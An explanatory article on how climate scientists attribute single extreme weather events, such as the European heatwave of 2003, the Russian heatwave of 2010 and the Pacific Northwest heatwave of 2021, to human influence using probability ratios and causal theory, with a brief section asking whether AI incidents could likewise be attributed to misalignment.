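# Extreme event attribution, and whether AI incidents can be attributed to misalignment in the same way

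## What it means to attribute a single event to a cause

Extreme event attribution is a branch of climate science that estimates how much human-caused climate change altered the likelihood or severity of a particular heatwave, flood, drought or storm. It developed over roughly the last twenty years. Researchers now often publish results within days of the damage, while newspapers and relief agencies are still asking what caused it. People have since begun to ask a similar question about artificial intelligence, namely whether an AI system did damage because it pursued something its makers never intended. The methods for answering the climate question are older and far better developed.

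For a long time climate scientists declined to say whether climate change had caused a single event. *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (2016), a report by the National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, gives the typical reply as "We cannot attribute any single event to climate change." One reason was that heatwaves and floods occurred long before industry did, and each has many causes at once. Another was that the evidence for human influence concerned the climate as a whole. According to *Q&A* (Tandon, 2024), a history of the field for the website Carbon Brief, the UN's climate panel could not yet attribute most of the observed warming to greenhouse gases in 1990, but reported consistent evidence of a human signal in 2001. Allen, Pall and colleagues (2007), in *Scientific Challenges in the Attribution of Harm to Human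 Influence on Climate*, an article for lawyers, point out that nobody suffers harm from a change in the global average alone. They would endorse both the statement that human influence played a substantial role in causing the European heatwave of 2003 and the statement that nobody can in principle attribute a single weather event to human influence. The statements are compatible only because "causing" here means raising the risk of the heatwave, while "attribute" means showing that it would not have happened without human influence.

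Suppose someone loads a die so that a six comes up twice as often, and it comes up six. We can say that the loading made this result twice as likely, but not that it caused three of the dots and chance caused the other three. Weather is similar. Because the atmosphere is chaotic and storms reinforce themselves, nobody can divide a storm's rain into natural and man-made amounts.

Researchers compare the real world with a counterfactual, the same world with the suspected cause removed. They run a climate model many times with today's greenhouse gas levels and many times without the human contribution, starting each run from slightly different conditions, and count how often an event like the observed one occurs. The event's probability is called p1 with the cause present and p0 without it. Each run must start long enough before the event that the initial weather no longer affects this probability.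 Today's weather almost entirely determines whether there will be a storm tomorrow, so a simulation started today would show almost no effect from greenhouse gases.

Removing a cause also means deciding what to leave in place. Allen and colleagues keep solar and volcanic activity as they actually were. An eruption in 2002 would have made a hot summer in 2003 less likely, but there was no such eruption, so the comparison doesn't include one. *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) allows a shortcut that uses the late nineteenth-century climate to represent the world without emissions. The shortcut works if natural influences have mattered little since then compared with human ones. This is usually the case, according to World Weather Attribution's *Pathways and Pitfalls in extreme event attribution*, which summarizes one research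 group's experience.

### Measuring the difference

Before researchers can count events like the one that occurred, they must define such an event by its area, duration, variable and threshold. For heatwaves in India, World Weather Attribution often uses the highest daily maximum temperature of the year at one place, because it reflects the danger to people who work outdoors. For Europe and North America, it prefers the hottest three-day average, because the most vulnerable people there are indoors. For large floods, it averages the rain over a river basin or calculates the river's flow.

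How an event is defined affects the result. A definition that follows the actual event too closely will make any event look exceptional, since, as Allen and colleagues put it, "Given sufficient detail, every meteorological situation is unprecedented." Averaging over a large area has the opposite problem because it smooths out local noise, and Philip and colleagues note that the change in likelihood is then larger. Two careful teams can therefore publish quite different figures for what the public regards as one heatwave.

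The return period is the average time between events at least as extreme as the observed one, in a given climate. It equals 1/p, where p is the yearly probability of such an event. A return period of 100 years means a 1 in 100 chance every year, so two such events can occur in successive summers. World Weather Attribution estimated that the rain behind the Jakarta floods of January 2014 had a return period of only 4 to 13 years, which suggested that the city was very vulnerable. The rain that flooded Chennai in December 2015 had a return period of 600 to 2,500 years, too rare to be worth defending against.

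Two figures then express the difference between the worlds:

Probability ratio: PR = p1/p0

Fraction of attributable risk: FAR = 1 − p0/p1

If a heatwave has a probability of 1/1000 a year without human influence and 1/100 a year with it, the probability ratio is 10 and the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is 0.9. Over a thousand years, we would expect about ten such heatwaves in the present climate and about one in the counterfactual climate, so removing the human influence would remove nine-tenths of the present risk. The ratio and the FAR carry the same information, but large ratios all give a FAR close to 1, so a ratio of 10 gives 0.9 and a ratio of 100 gives 0.99. In 2016, the National Academies advised researchers to publish the ratio, or the two return periods, because readers are less likely to misinterpret them than the FAR.

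Researchers can also hold the rarity fixed and ask how much the intensity changed. This change, ΔI, is the difference in intensity between, for example, a 1-in-100-year heatwave in the present climate and a 1-in-100-year heatwave in the counterfactual one. Because ΔI compares two equally rare events, it does not divide either event into parts with different causes.

The two kinds of result can both be true of the same heatwave, even when one sounds negligible and the other enormous. Warming can make a heatwave only half a degree hotter but ten times more likely, because very hot summers lie in the tail of the temperature curve, where probability drops steeply. Suppose that each additional half degree in the tail makes a summer ten times rarer. If the whole curve shifts half a degree warmer, the probability of reaching any threshold in the tail rises to what it used to be for a threshold half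 a degree lower, which is ten times higher.

For a tail of this exponential shape, PR = exp(ΔI/s), where s is the extra heat that cuts the probability by a factor of about 2.7. In the example, s is roughly 0.22°C. The less summers vary from year to year, the smaller s is, and the more a modest warming multiplies the probability. The example is plausible, since Allen and colleagues give similar numbers for the European summer of 2003, the subject of the first attribution study.

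### Necessary and sufficient causes

A FAR of 0.9 describes a class of events. Whether it justifies saying "emissions caused this heatwave" depends on what "caused" means, and the field had no definition of the word until *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) proposed one. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, had developed a mathematical theory of causation from David Hume's idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred. The theory distinguishes observing from intervening. For example, a falling barometer precedes rain, but pushing its needle down does not make it rain.

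Let X be the suspected cause, here emissions, and Y the event, here the heatwave. Pearl's theory distinguishes two probabilities:

- The probability of necessary causation, PN, is the probability that Y would not have happened without X, given that both did happen.
- The probability of sufficient causation, PS, is the probability that Y would have happened with X present, given that neither did happen.

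Nobody can observe either directly, because no summer happens twice. Under two assumptions, however, both follow from p0 and p1:

PN = 1 − p0/p1

PS = 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0)

The probability of necessity (PN) equals the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) when two assumptions hold. The first is exogeneity, which means that no common factor influences both the cause and the event. Low air pressure, for example, is a common factor behind a falling barometer and rain. Climate simulations meet this assumption because the experimenters set the greenhouse gas levels themselves. The second is monotonicity, which means that the cause never prevents the event. In this case, emissions must never prevent a heatwave that would have happened without them.

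In the example, PN = 1 − 0.001/0.01 = 0.9, while PS = 1 − 0.99/0.999, or about 0.009. Suppose there are 1,000 summers, each with its own natural weather, and each happens twice, once with emissions and once without. One summer has the heatwave either way, nine have it only with emissions, and 990 never have it. Nine of the ten heatwaves that occur with emissions would not have occurred without them, so PN is 0.9. Adding emissions to the 999 summers that had no heatwave without them produces only nine heatwaves, so PS is 9/999. A heatwave this severe is therefore very rare without emissions, and it is still rare with them because it also needs unusual natural weather.

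Without the monotonicity assumption, 0.9 is only a lower bound on PN. The same counts would arise if the emissions had prevented the one natural heatwave and produced ten new ones. All ten would then have needed the emissions, and PN would be 1. Hannart and colleagues defend monotonicity on physical grounds, because for many kinds of event it is hard to think of conditions in which greenhouse gases would prevent the event. The assumption may not hold for every summer, since a century without emissions would have changed the weather of any given year, but if it fails, 0.9 is too low.

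Hannart and colleagues illustrate the difference between necessary and sufficient causation with a gunshot. Someone fires a gun in a public place that looks deserted and hits a person standing a kilometre away. The probability that the shot was sufficient to cause the injury (PS) is close to zero, because the slightest gust could have made the bullet miss. The probability that it was necessary (PN) is close to one. PN is what matters in court, and Hannart and colleagues place the threshold in civil cases at a PN of 1/2, which corresponds to a probability ratio of 2. PS is more useful to a government that wants to know what continued emissions will cost. The example also shows that an event with many causes can be attributed to one of them. The objection that it can't requires a cause to be both necessary and sufficient, and by that standard the shooter did not cause the injury.

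The event definition also affects how necessary or sufficient a cause is. The table applies the formulas to three cases.

| Event | p0 | p1 | PR | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heatwave, in one given year | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| The same heatwave, at least once in 200 years | 0.18 | 0.87 | 4.8 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| A common event that becomes almost certain | 0.50 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

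The physics is the same in the top two rows, but dropping the requirement that the heatwave fall in one particular year is enough to make emissions a largely sufficient cause. Hannart and colleagues obtain about 0.8 for both probabilities in a similar calculation, but they caution that it treats the present risk as if it had applied throughout the 200 years. The climate warmed gradually, and allowing for this would lower PS in particular. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (Hannart and Naveau, 2017) later extended the approach from single events to long-term climate changes.

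### Who does the work

Friederike Otto, Geert Jan van Oldenborgh and the non-profit Climate Central founded World Weather Attribution in 2014. The group has since completed more than 100 studies. Most are rapid attribution studies, published within days or weeks using a method agreed beforehand. The method has eight steps. The team picks an event, defines it, looks for a trend in the measurements, checks which climate models can reproduce such extremes, runs the comparison, combines the results, examines how exposed and vulnerable people were, and publishes.

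The group picks events by their impact, not by the answer it expects, and some of its studies find that climate change did not worsen the event. This was the case for the São Paulo drought of 2014–2015. The city's population had grown by about 20% in 20 years, water use per person had grown even faster, and the supply system had not kept up. The evidence can also conflict, as it did for the winter storms that hit Europe in January 2018. The models showed a slight increase in the probability of such storms, while the measurements showed a large decrease. The group suspects that new buildings, trees and wind turbines had roughened the land surface and slowed the wind, an effect the models leave out.

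ClimaMeter's researchers instead look for past weather patterns that resemble the one behind the event, and compare conditions under the recent ones with conditions under those from 1950–1987. This is close to the storyline approach, which takes the weather pattern as given and estimates how much worse the cause made the event. When Storm Adam dropped about 632 mm of rain in 36 hours on Pego, in eastern Spain, in October 2026, ClimaMeter found that such patterns now produce about 7% more rain than they did in 1950–1987. But the change over eastern Spain itself was not statistically significant.

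National weather services have worked on event attribution from early on. Peter Stott of Britain's Met Office co-wrote the first attribution study, and van Oldenborgh co-led World Weather Attribution from the Dutch weather service, KNMI. In late 2025 the European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service announced a permanent attribution office, which aims to produce two assessments a month, each within a week of the event.

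### The same question about AI

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or nearly did. Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims or use means that its developers and users did not intend. The claim that misalignment caused an incident has the same form as the claim about emissions and the heatwave, with the tendency as X and the incident as Y. In the necessary sense, it means that the incident would not have happened had the model lacked the tendency. Investigators of AI incidents can put the actual model back into the situation many times with one condition changed, which climate scientists cannot do with the Earth. But the counterfactual is harder to specify. A climate modeller can remove the extra carbon dioxide from a simulated atmosphere and leave everything else alone, but it is much less clear that anyone can do the same with a tendency in an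 AI model. Without some way of doing that, there is no p0 to compare with.

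## The European heatwave of 2003 and the Russian heatwave of 2010

In January 2003, the Thames was flooding Oxford and had come within about 30 centimetres of Myles Allen's kitchen door. Allen, a climate physicist at the University of Oxford, was writing *Liability for climate change* (2003), an essay for *Nature*. A Met Office representative had just said on the radio that global warming might make such floods more frequent, but that nobody could attribute this one to past emissions. According to Tandon, who quotes the essay's opening, Allen wondered whether such attribution would always be impossible in principle or was only impossible at the time. The essay was also headed by the question of whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate.

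Allen proposed treating attribution as a question of risk. Epidemiologists already used the fraction of attributable risk to estimate how much of a disease in a population they could attribute to some exposure, and the same fraction could be applied to floods and heatwaves. Otto (2017), in *Attribution of Weather and Climate Events*, writes that researchers had considered it impossible to attribute individual extreme events until Allen described this method. Scientists were the first to use the idea, and lawsuits eventually followed.

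The summer of 2003 was the hottest on record in central and western Europe and caused an estimated 20,000 excess deaths. Brahic, reporting for the news site SciDev.Net in 2004, puts the toll in France alone at 14,000. Late in 2004, Peter Stott of the Met Office, Dáithí Stone and Allen published the first attribution study of a single event, *Human contribution to the European heatwave of 2003*, in *Nature*. In the same issue, Allen and Lord's *Who will pay for the damaging consequences of climate change?* (2004) returned to the legal questions.

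### How the first study worked

Stott, Stone and Allen defined their event as a hot summer, measured by the average seasonal temperature over a large part of continental Europe and the Mediterranean. They did not study the August heatwave that killed most of the victims. According to Oxford University slides on the study, the climate model's grid squares over Europe were about 250 km wide, so the conclusions apply only to seasonal averages over large areas.

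The IPCC (2007), the UN's climate panel, describes the study in its fourth assessment report. The researchers first found that human influence had probably warmed the region's summers, and that natural influences alone could not account for the observed change. They then used simulations with and without human influence to estimate how often a summer in the climate of the 1990s would be more than 1.6°C warmer than the 1961–1990 average. Only the summer of 2003 had exceeded that threshold since the record began in 1851.

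The summer of 2003 was hotter than the threshold, but using its actual temperature would tailor the definition too closely to the event. Very few simulated summers would be that hot, so the estimate would depend on the far end of the temperature curve, where models are hardest to check. It would probably also give a larger estimate of warming's effect. Suppose that summer temperatures follow a bell curve and that the climate warms by half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much summers vary. A summer two standard deviations above the old average becomes about 2.9 times more likely, and one three standard deviations above it becomes about 4.6 times more likely. Stott, Stone and Allen had assumed that the exact threshold made little difference to the FAR, but *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* (Otto, Massey and colleagues, 2012) showed that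 it does matter for heatwaves.

The researchers calculated a range of values for p0 and p1, because both the amount of human-caused warming and the natural variability were uncertain. From these they calculated a range of values for the FAR, with a mean of 0.75, which corresponds to a fourfold increase in risk. Their headline conclusion was more cautious, stating that human influence had "very likely" at least doubled the risk. In the IPCC's vocabulary, "very likely" means a probability above 90%. A doubling is also Hannart and colleagues' threshold for civil cases.

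The main weakness was Stott, Stone and Allen's assumption that warming had shifted the whole temperature curve without widening it. They assumed this because their model projected no change in how much the region's summers vary. The IPCC cites some evidence that European summers had become slightly more variable since 1961, and another analysis in which drying soils and vegetation make hot summers more extreme in a warmer climate. If emissions also widened the curve, 0.75 is too low. Slow natural changes in the Atlantic could also have warmed European summers, and the estimate would be too high if the study attributed some of that warming to humans.

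Later accounts of the same summer give different numbers. The Oxford University slides put the best guess at a factor of 6 to 10, not 4. Part of this gap may come from how the estimates were averaged. The probability ratio equals 1/(1 − FAR), so averaging the ratios gives a higher figure than averaging the FARs and converting the result. For example, if the FAR is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9, its average is 0.75, which converts to a ratio of 4, while the corresponding ratios of 2.5 and 10 average 6.25.

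Dann Mitchell, a climate scientist at the University of Bristol, and co-authors later returned to 2003 to study deaths. They combined the number of extra deaths per degree in a given city with simulations of the summer with and without human influence. As Tandon reports, they attributed 64 of an estimated 315 heat deaths in London to climate change, or about a fifth. This share looks small beside the fourfold increase in risk because Mitchell's calculation depends on how much hotter emissions made the summer, while the original study estimated how often such a summer would occur. Researchers still used the summer of 2003 as a baseline as late as 2026, but a heatwave in Russia made people notice the difference between these two kinds of estimate.

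### Russia, July 2010

The Russian heatwave lasted from early July until the middle of August 2010. July was more than 5°C hotter than normal. About 55,000 people died, the year's harvest fell by a quarter, and the economy lost more than 15 billion dollars. The immediate cause was a block, a high-pressure system that stays in one place and keeps other weather out. It drew subtropical air northwards and kept the sky clear, and the drought that came with it probably made the heat worse.

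Dole, Hoerling and colleagues (2011), in *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?*, asked whether anyone could have given early warning of the heatwave. Forecasters might have anticipated it if greenhouse gases or unusual sea temperatures had driven it. Dole and colleagues averaged July temperatures over a large area of western Russia, roughly centred on Moscow, and found no significant warming between 1880 and 2009. A straight line fitted to the measurements fell by 0.1°C over the 130 years. The ten hottest Julys before 2010 were scattered across the whole period, with only modest clusters in the 1930s, 1980s and 2000s.

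Dole and colleagues also ran two models of the atmosphere 50 times each with the sea temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide of July 2010, and another 50 times each with average conditions for 1971–2000. On average, the 2010 conditions produced only a weak response, and its pattern did not match the real one. But a few individual runs produced a block and a heatwave much like those over Russia, purely by chance. A separate forecasting model showed no sign of prolonged blocking when researchers started it from the conditions of early June. It showed prolonged blocking when they started it from late June, but the block had already formed by then. Dole and colleagues concluded that the heatwave was mainly due to natural variability within the atmosphere, and that greenhouse warming was very unlikely to have contributed substantially to its magnitude.

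Later the same year, Rahmstorf and Coumou (2011), in *Increase of Extreme Events in a Warming World*, estimated an 80% probability that the July record would not have occurred without climate warming. Their aim was to calculate how many new records a warming climate should produce, and Moscow was one of their examples.

In an unchanging climate, the latest of n years has a 1/n chance of being the hottest, because each year is equally likely to hold the record. Skeptical Science's *Extreme Events Increase With Global Warming* has a chart comparing this rule with the records expected in Moscow. After about 125 years of measurements, the rule gives less than a 1% chance of a record each year, or about 0.08 records per decade.

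To estimate how warming changes that number, Rahmstorf and Coumou divided the Moscow series into a slowly changing trend and random variation around it. They then generated 100,000 artificial series with the same trend and new random variation, and counted the records in the last decade of each. The average was roughly 0.4 records per decade, about five times as many as in an unchanging climate. One in five of these records would have happened anyway, so the FAR is 1 − 1/5, which is the 80%.

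The size of the effect depends on the ratio of the trend to the natural variability. The global average temperature varies little from year to year, so for global records the same method gives an increase from 0.1 to 2.8 records in a decade. A later analysis of 150,000 temperature series from around the world supports the approach. In an update to their blog post *The Moscow Warming Hole* (2011), Rahmstorf and Coumou report that local heat records had become five times as frequent as in an unchanging climate.

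### Magnitude and frequency

A newspaper reader in 2011 could thus have learned both that the heatwave was mainly natural and that it probably would not have happened without warming. Allen and colleagues had already warned in 2007 that each side in a lawsuit could always find an expert, possibly even the same one, to endorse statements that seemed to support its case.

Otto and colleagues argued that the two papers did not substantively contradict each other. Dole and Rahmstorf both reviewed their paper before publication. The team needed far more simulations than Dole's 50 per model to estimate how the probability of such a July had changed, so they ran them on volunteers' home computers through a project called weatherathome. They compared about 1,200 simulations of the 2000s with about 1,600 of the 1960s.

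In the climate of the 1960s, a July as hot as that of 2010 had a return period of 99 years, compared with 33 years in the 2000s. The probability had therefore tripled, and the FAR was 1 − 33/99, or about 0.67. Most of the present risk of such a heatwave came from the warming between the two decades, which is the kind of claim Rahmstorf and Coumou had made.

The same simulations also support Dole and colleagues, because they show that natural variability could have produced most of the heat. In the simulations, a 1-in-33-year July was about 1°C hotter in the 2000s than in the 1960s. July 2010 was more than 5°C above normal, so an equally rare July in the 1960s would still have been more than 4°C above normal.

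Both results come from the same shift of the temperature curve. If we treat the curve's tail as exponential, with PR = exp(ΔI/s), a shift of 1°C and a probability ratio of 3 give an s of about 0.9°C. In the earlier example, where half a degree made a summer ten times more likely, s was 0.22°C. Monthly temperatures in one part of Russia vary a lot, so 1°C of warming only tripled the probability.

The ratio is more trustworthy than the return periods behind it. Otto and colleagues also estimated the change from measurements alone, and found a return period of about 1,000 years without the warming trend and about 250 years with it. This is again a three- to fourfold increase in likelihood, but 250 years is much longer than the climate model's 33. The model was about 3°C too warm in this region, so the team had to correct its temperatures before comparing them with those observed in July. They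 describe their results as illustrative for this reason.

### What the two papers still disagreed about

Otto later wrote that the difference between intensity and frequency "largely resolved the discrepancy", but it did not resolve a disagreement about whether western Russia had warmed in July at all. Without warming, the temperature curve has not shifted, so ΔI is zero and the probability ratio is exp(0), or 1. Emissions would then have changed neither the magnitude of the heatwave nor its frequency. Someone who accepts Dole's finding of no trend therefore cannot also accept a fivefold increase in records, even though the two papers addressed different questions.

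The three papers did not even measure the same thing:

| Paper | Place | How it looked for a trend | July warming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dole and colleagues | Western Russia | Straight line, 1880–2009 | None | Magnitude mainly natural |
| Rahmstorf and Coumou | Moscow | Curved line from 1880 | Strong since about 1980 | Five times as many records |
| Otto and colleagues | Western Russia | Comparison with global temperature, 1950–2009 | 1.9 times the global average | Three times as likely, about 1°C hotter |

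Rahmstorf and Coumou blamed the missing trend partly on a correction for the urban heat island, the extra warmth that a growing city adds to its thermometer readings. In the NASA data they examined, this correction removed 1.8°C of warming since 1880 from every month of Moscow's record, although the city's heat island is mostly a winter phenomenon. Summers had warmed by about 1.7°C before the correction, but July had cooled slightly after it. Dole confirmed to them that his team had used data with such a correction. Rahmstorf and Coumou also checked satellite measurements of a large region around the city, which showed July warming by 1.4°C between 1979 and 2009, even without the record year of 2010.

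The choice of period also affects the trend. A straight line from 1880 can hide warming that only began around 1980, while one that starts in 1950 leaves out the hot Julys of the 1930s and so looks steeper. Otto and colleagues started in 1950 because they considered the measurements more reliable from then on. They used the same region as Dole and colleagues, not just the city, and found a statistically significant trend similar to the warming in areas to the west and south. They concluded that natural variability had obscured a real trend, so they agreed with Rahmstorf and Coumou that there was a real trend before reconciling the two conclusions. The evidence favours them, especially as the satellite data do not depend on city thermometers.

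Dole and colleagues also considered frequency. They saw no clear sign of a trend towards more warm extremes, and their climate models showed none up to 2009 either. But they added that western Russia might be "on the cusp of a period" in which the probability of such heatwaves rises rapidly. The dispute about frequency therefore seems to have been partly about whether this rise had already begun, as the others believed, or might soon begin.

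None of the three papers estimated how frequent such heatwaves would be in a climate without human influence. Rahmstorf and Coumou calculated the effect of the local warming, whatever its cause, and Otto and colleagues compared two decades. Other research attributes most of the warming between those decades to greenhouse gases, so it is reasonable to think that emissions made the heatwave considerably more likely. But Otto and colleagues wrote that they had not assessed the fraction of the risk due to human-caused climate change. *First results from weatherathome experiment*, on the project's own website, is less careful and attributes an increase of three to four times to "anthropogenic climate change".

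### Using the wrong number

Confusing frequency with magnitude can lead to large errors. Tandon describes a study that applied the 80% for Russia to the more than 55,000 deaths and attributed almost 45,000 of them to human-caused climate change. Critics of this method object that it assumes an event has no impact until it crosses the researchers' threshold, which here would mean that a July just short of the record would have killed nobody. If warming added about 1°C to a July that was more than 5°C above normal, many people would have died even without it. The 80% measures how much rarer such a July would have been without warming. Calculating how many deaths warming caused requires an estimate of how many people would have died in a slightly cooler July.

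Otto therefore argues that a figure for the role of climate change is meaningful only if researchers state which question they asked. The figure depends on the variable they study as well as on whether they ask about magnitude or frequency. For the same heatwave, they can find that climate change made the temperature about ten times more likely but hardly changed the probability of the heat stress on the human body, which also depends on humidity. Otto suggests that a health professional might want the figure for heat stress, and a farmer the one for temperature.

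## The Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021

At the end of June 2021, parts of the north-western United States and western Canada reached the highest temperatures ever measured there. On 29 June the village of Lytton, in British Columbia, reached 49.6°C, a Canadian record, and soon afterwards a wildfire destroyed most of it. The heat killed an estimated 619 people in British Columbia, 196 in Washington and 100 in Oregon, and later led to a wrongful death suit. Weather stations tied or broke 156 all-time records in six days, according to the University of Washington's *A New Paper Synthesizing Studies on the June 2021 Pacific Northwest Heat* (2025).

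In early July, a team of 27 scientists published World Weather Attribution's rapid study, *Western North American extreme heat virtually impossible without human-caused climate change*. The peer-reviewed version, *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* by Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), appeared seventeen months later. The team followed its usual protocol, but the heatwave was so extreme that the standard statistical methods did not work.

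### Choosing and defining the event

Extreme weather happens somewhere almost every day, so World Weather Attribution needs rules for choosing which events to study. In 2021, an event qualified if it killed at least 100 people, or affected at least a million people or half the population. Nobody can count heat deaths within days, so the group relies on more indirect signs of harm for heatwaves.

These rules make the collection of studies unrepresentative. Melting snow used to cause occasional spring floods in England, as in 1947, but nobody conducts a rapid study of a flood that no longer happens. People also ask about climate change mostly when they already suspect its influence. The Breakthrough Institute's *Do Climate Attribution Studies Tell the Full Story?* describes a "cascade of selection effects" that biases the studies as a whole. World Weather Attribution largely agrees, and warns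 against combining its results to measure how extremes are changing worldwide. This bias does not show that the estimate for any particular heatwave is wrong.

The team defined the event by the hottest day of the year, averaged over a rectangle that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver, where more than 9.4 million people live in and around the cities. The rectangle leaves out the rainforest to the west and the dry land to the east, because the team wanted to describe the heat that most people had experienced. The team used the daily maximum temperature because it had dominated the news and was available from many climate models, although some evidence suggests that averages over several days better reflect the harm to health. Five-day and ten-day averages showed very similar trends.

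The temperatures came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a weather model. The regional average peaked at 39.7°C, compared with a previous record of 34.0°C.

### Fitting a curve to the hottest days

Seventy years of data cannot directly show how often a 1-in-1,000-year heatwave occurs. Researchers therefore fit a curve to the hottest day of each year and use it to estimate the probability of even hotter days. They use the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which statistical theory recommends for the largest values in long series. It gives the probability that the hottest day of the year, X, is no hotter than some temperature x:

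P(X ≤ x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

- The location, μ, sets the position of the curve. The hottest day exceeds μ in about 63% of years.
- The scale, σ, measures how much the hottest day varies from year to year.
- The shape, ξ, determines how quickly the probability falls in the tail. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and σ is the s in the earlier formula PR = exp(ΔI/s). If ξ is positive, the probability falls more slowly. If ξ is negative, the curve ends at an upper limit of μ − σ/ξ, and any higher temperature has a probability of zero.

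Climate change enters through the location:

μ = μ₀ + αT

Here T is the global average temperature, μ₀ is the location when T is zero, and α is the number of degrees by which the region's hottest days warm for each degree of global warming. The team smooths T over four years to reduce the influence of El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific. It calculates p1 with T at its 2021 value and p0 with T 1.2°C lower, to represent the late nineteenth century. The curve therefore shifts by ΔI = 1.2α between the two climates. The method keeps σ and ξ the same, so it assumes, as the first study of the 2003 heatwave did, that warming shifts the curve without widening it.

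A positive α does not prove that emissions caused the shift. In *On the attribution of weather events to climate change*, Sherman, Huybers and Tziperman (2023) fitted such curves to a simulated climate without human influence. Extreme heat in Australia still appeared to depend strongly on global temperature, because El Niño affected both. They acknowledge that World Weather Attribution also requires evidence from climate models before it attributes an event to climate change. The problem is probably small in the Pacific Northwest, where Philip and colleagues found almost no correlation between El Niño and the hottest day of the year.

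### A heatwave above the upper limit

The curve fitted the data up to 2020 very well. The region's hottest days had warmed about twice as fast as the planet, which is plausible because land warms faster in summer than the global average. But ξ was about −0.4, which gave the curve an upper limit of 35.5°C for 2021, give or take 1.3°C. Under this curve, 39.7°C was impossible even in today's climate, so p1 and p0 were both zero and the probability ratio was undefined.

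Philip and colleagues compared three ways of treating the data from 2021:

| Treatment of 2021 | Return period today | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | Infinite | The heatwave should have been impossible |
| Leave out the value, but require an upper limit above 39.7°C | At least 10,000 years | The curve fits the earlier years noticeably worse |
| Include it | About 1,000 years | The heatwave must belong to the same distribution as earlier ones |

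The team found none of these options fully satisfying, but decided to include 2021. Researchers often leave out the event they are studying because they have drawn the study area around the worst of the weather, which makes the last value misleadingly high. The team had chosen the general region because of the heat, but the exact area because of its population and terrain. The estimated return period of 1,000 years was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that extended down to 100 years and no upper bound given.

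Results for individual weather stations were similar when the team included data from 2021. The estimated return period was about 700 years for the 46.7°C recorded at Portland's airport, 300 years for the 42.2°C at Seattle's, and 1,000 years for the 41.4°C at New Westminster, near Vancouver. The lower bounds of these estimates were between 40 and 70 years.

### Testing and combining the models

The team estimated from the regional data alone that the heatwave was 3.1°C hotter (range 1.2 to 4.8°C) than an equally rare one in the late nineteenth century. The probability ratio was 390 (range 3.2 to infinity). Climate models can narrow these ranges and help show whether emissions explain the change.

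The team tested whether each model reproduced the seasonal cycle, the geographical pattern of the heat, and the values of σ and ξ. Twenty-one models passed, with 224 simulations in total. One high-resolution model failed because its hottest days varied too much from year to year.

The team calculated each model's own 1-in-1,000-year temperature in today's climate and how much rarer that temperature would have been in the cooler climate. These temperatures ranged from 30°C to 43°C. The team used them instead of a fixed 39.7°C because a model can be several degrees too warm or too cold. The estimates of ΔI ranged from 0.2 to 2.6°C, all smaller than the change estimated from the measurements.

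The team combined the results by giving more weight to the less uncertain estimates. It replaced infinite probability ratios with 10,000, which made the combined ratio more conservative. It concluded that climate change had made the heatwave about 2.0°C hotter, with a range of 1.2 to 2.8°C, and at least 150 times more likely. In a world with 2°C of global warming, 0.8°C more than in 2021, such heatwaves would occur roughly every 5 to 10 years, though this estimate is also very uncertain.

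If the return period is 1,000 years today and the ratio is at least 150, such a heatwave would have occurred at most once in 150,000 years without climate change, which is why the team called it "virtually impossible". The FAR is at least 0.993, so emissions were almost certainly a necessary cause. But they were far from sufficient, since the probability of sufficiency for any given year is about 0.001.

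The team gave no best estimate for the ratio because the curve's upper limit makes the ratio extremely sensitive. The table shows the ratio for different amounts of local warming if σ is 1.7°C and ξ is −0.2, both rounded from the fit that includes 2021.

| Return period today | 1°C of warming | 2°C of warming | 3°C of warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 6 | 86 | About 50,000 |
| 1,000 years | 24 | About 1 million | Infinite |

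The last ratio is infinite because the heatwave would have exceeded the upper limit in the cooler climate. Philip and colleagues write that their general conclusion does not depend strongly on the exact return period. This is true of ΔI, because the whole curve shifts by the same amount. It is also true of the direction of the change in likelihood, because climate change makes the heatwave more likely in every cell of the table. But the size of the ratio depends heavily on the return period, which the team could not estimate well. The claim that climate change made the heatwave about 2°C hotter is therefore more reliable than any particular probability ratio.

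The team also examined why the heat did so much harm. Fewer than half of the homes in the Seattle area had air conditioning, and in Vancouver only 39% did. Forecasters had predicted the heat, and the authorities issued warnings and opened cooling centres, but not every town had a plan for extreme heat. On 28 June, emergency departments in the US health region that includes Oregon and Washington recorded 1,038 visits for heat-related illness, compared with nine on the same date in 2019.

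### Publishing before peer review

World Weather Attribution released its figures before other scientists had reviewed them. Group members van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues defend this practice in *Lessons learned from five years of extreme weather ‘rapid attribution’*. They point out that publishing an attribution study in a journal typically takes a year or longer. The rapid studies use methods that have already passed peer review, and the group restricts them to types of event it has experience with. Critics object to the speed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the group released its study of the Southern California wildfires of January 2025 before the fires were fully out.

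Peer review changed the wording more than the results. Philip and colleagues submitted their paper in November 2021, and the editor asked for major and then minor revisions. The rapid study had relied partly on forecasts because the final weather data were not yet available, but the final data made little difference. The published paper still gives a return period of 1,000 years, a ratio of at least 150 and an increase of about 2°C. During the revision, Philip and Kew added to the main claim that it was also based on "a classical statistical approach". The rapid study had described the analysis behind the 1,000-year estimate as the "most realistic", whereas the paper explains at length why every option was unsatisfactory.

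The rapid study included a warning that all its numbers depended on the assumption that the heatwave was just very unlikely and not the result of some new effect. The reviewed paper depends on the same assumption, so readers of the rapid version were not badly misled. But the defence that the methods had passed peer review is weaker here than usual, because reviewers can approve a method in general without knowing whether it suits a heatwave more than 4°C above the upper limit it predicts.

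### Studying an event because it was extreme

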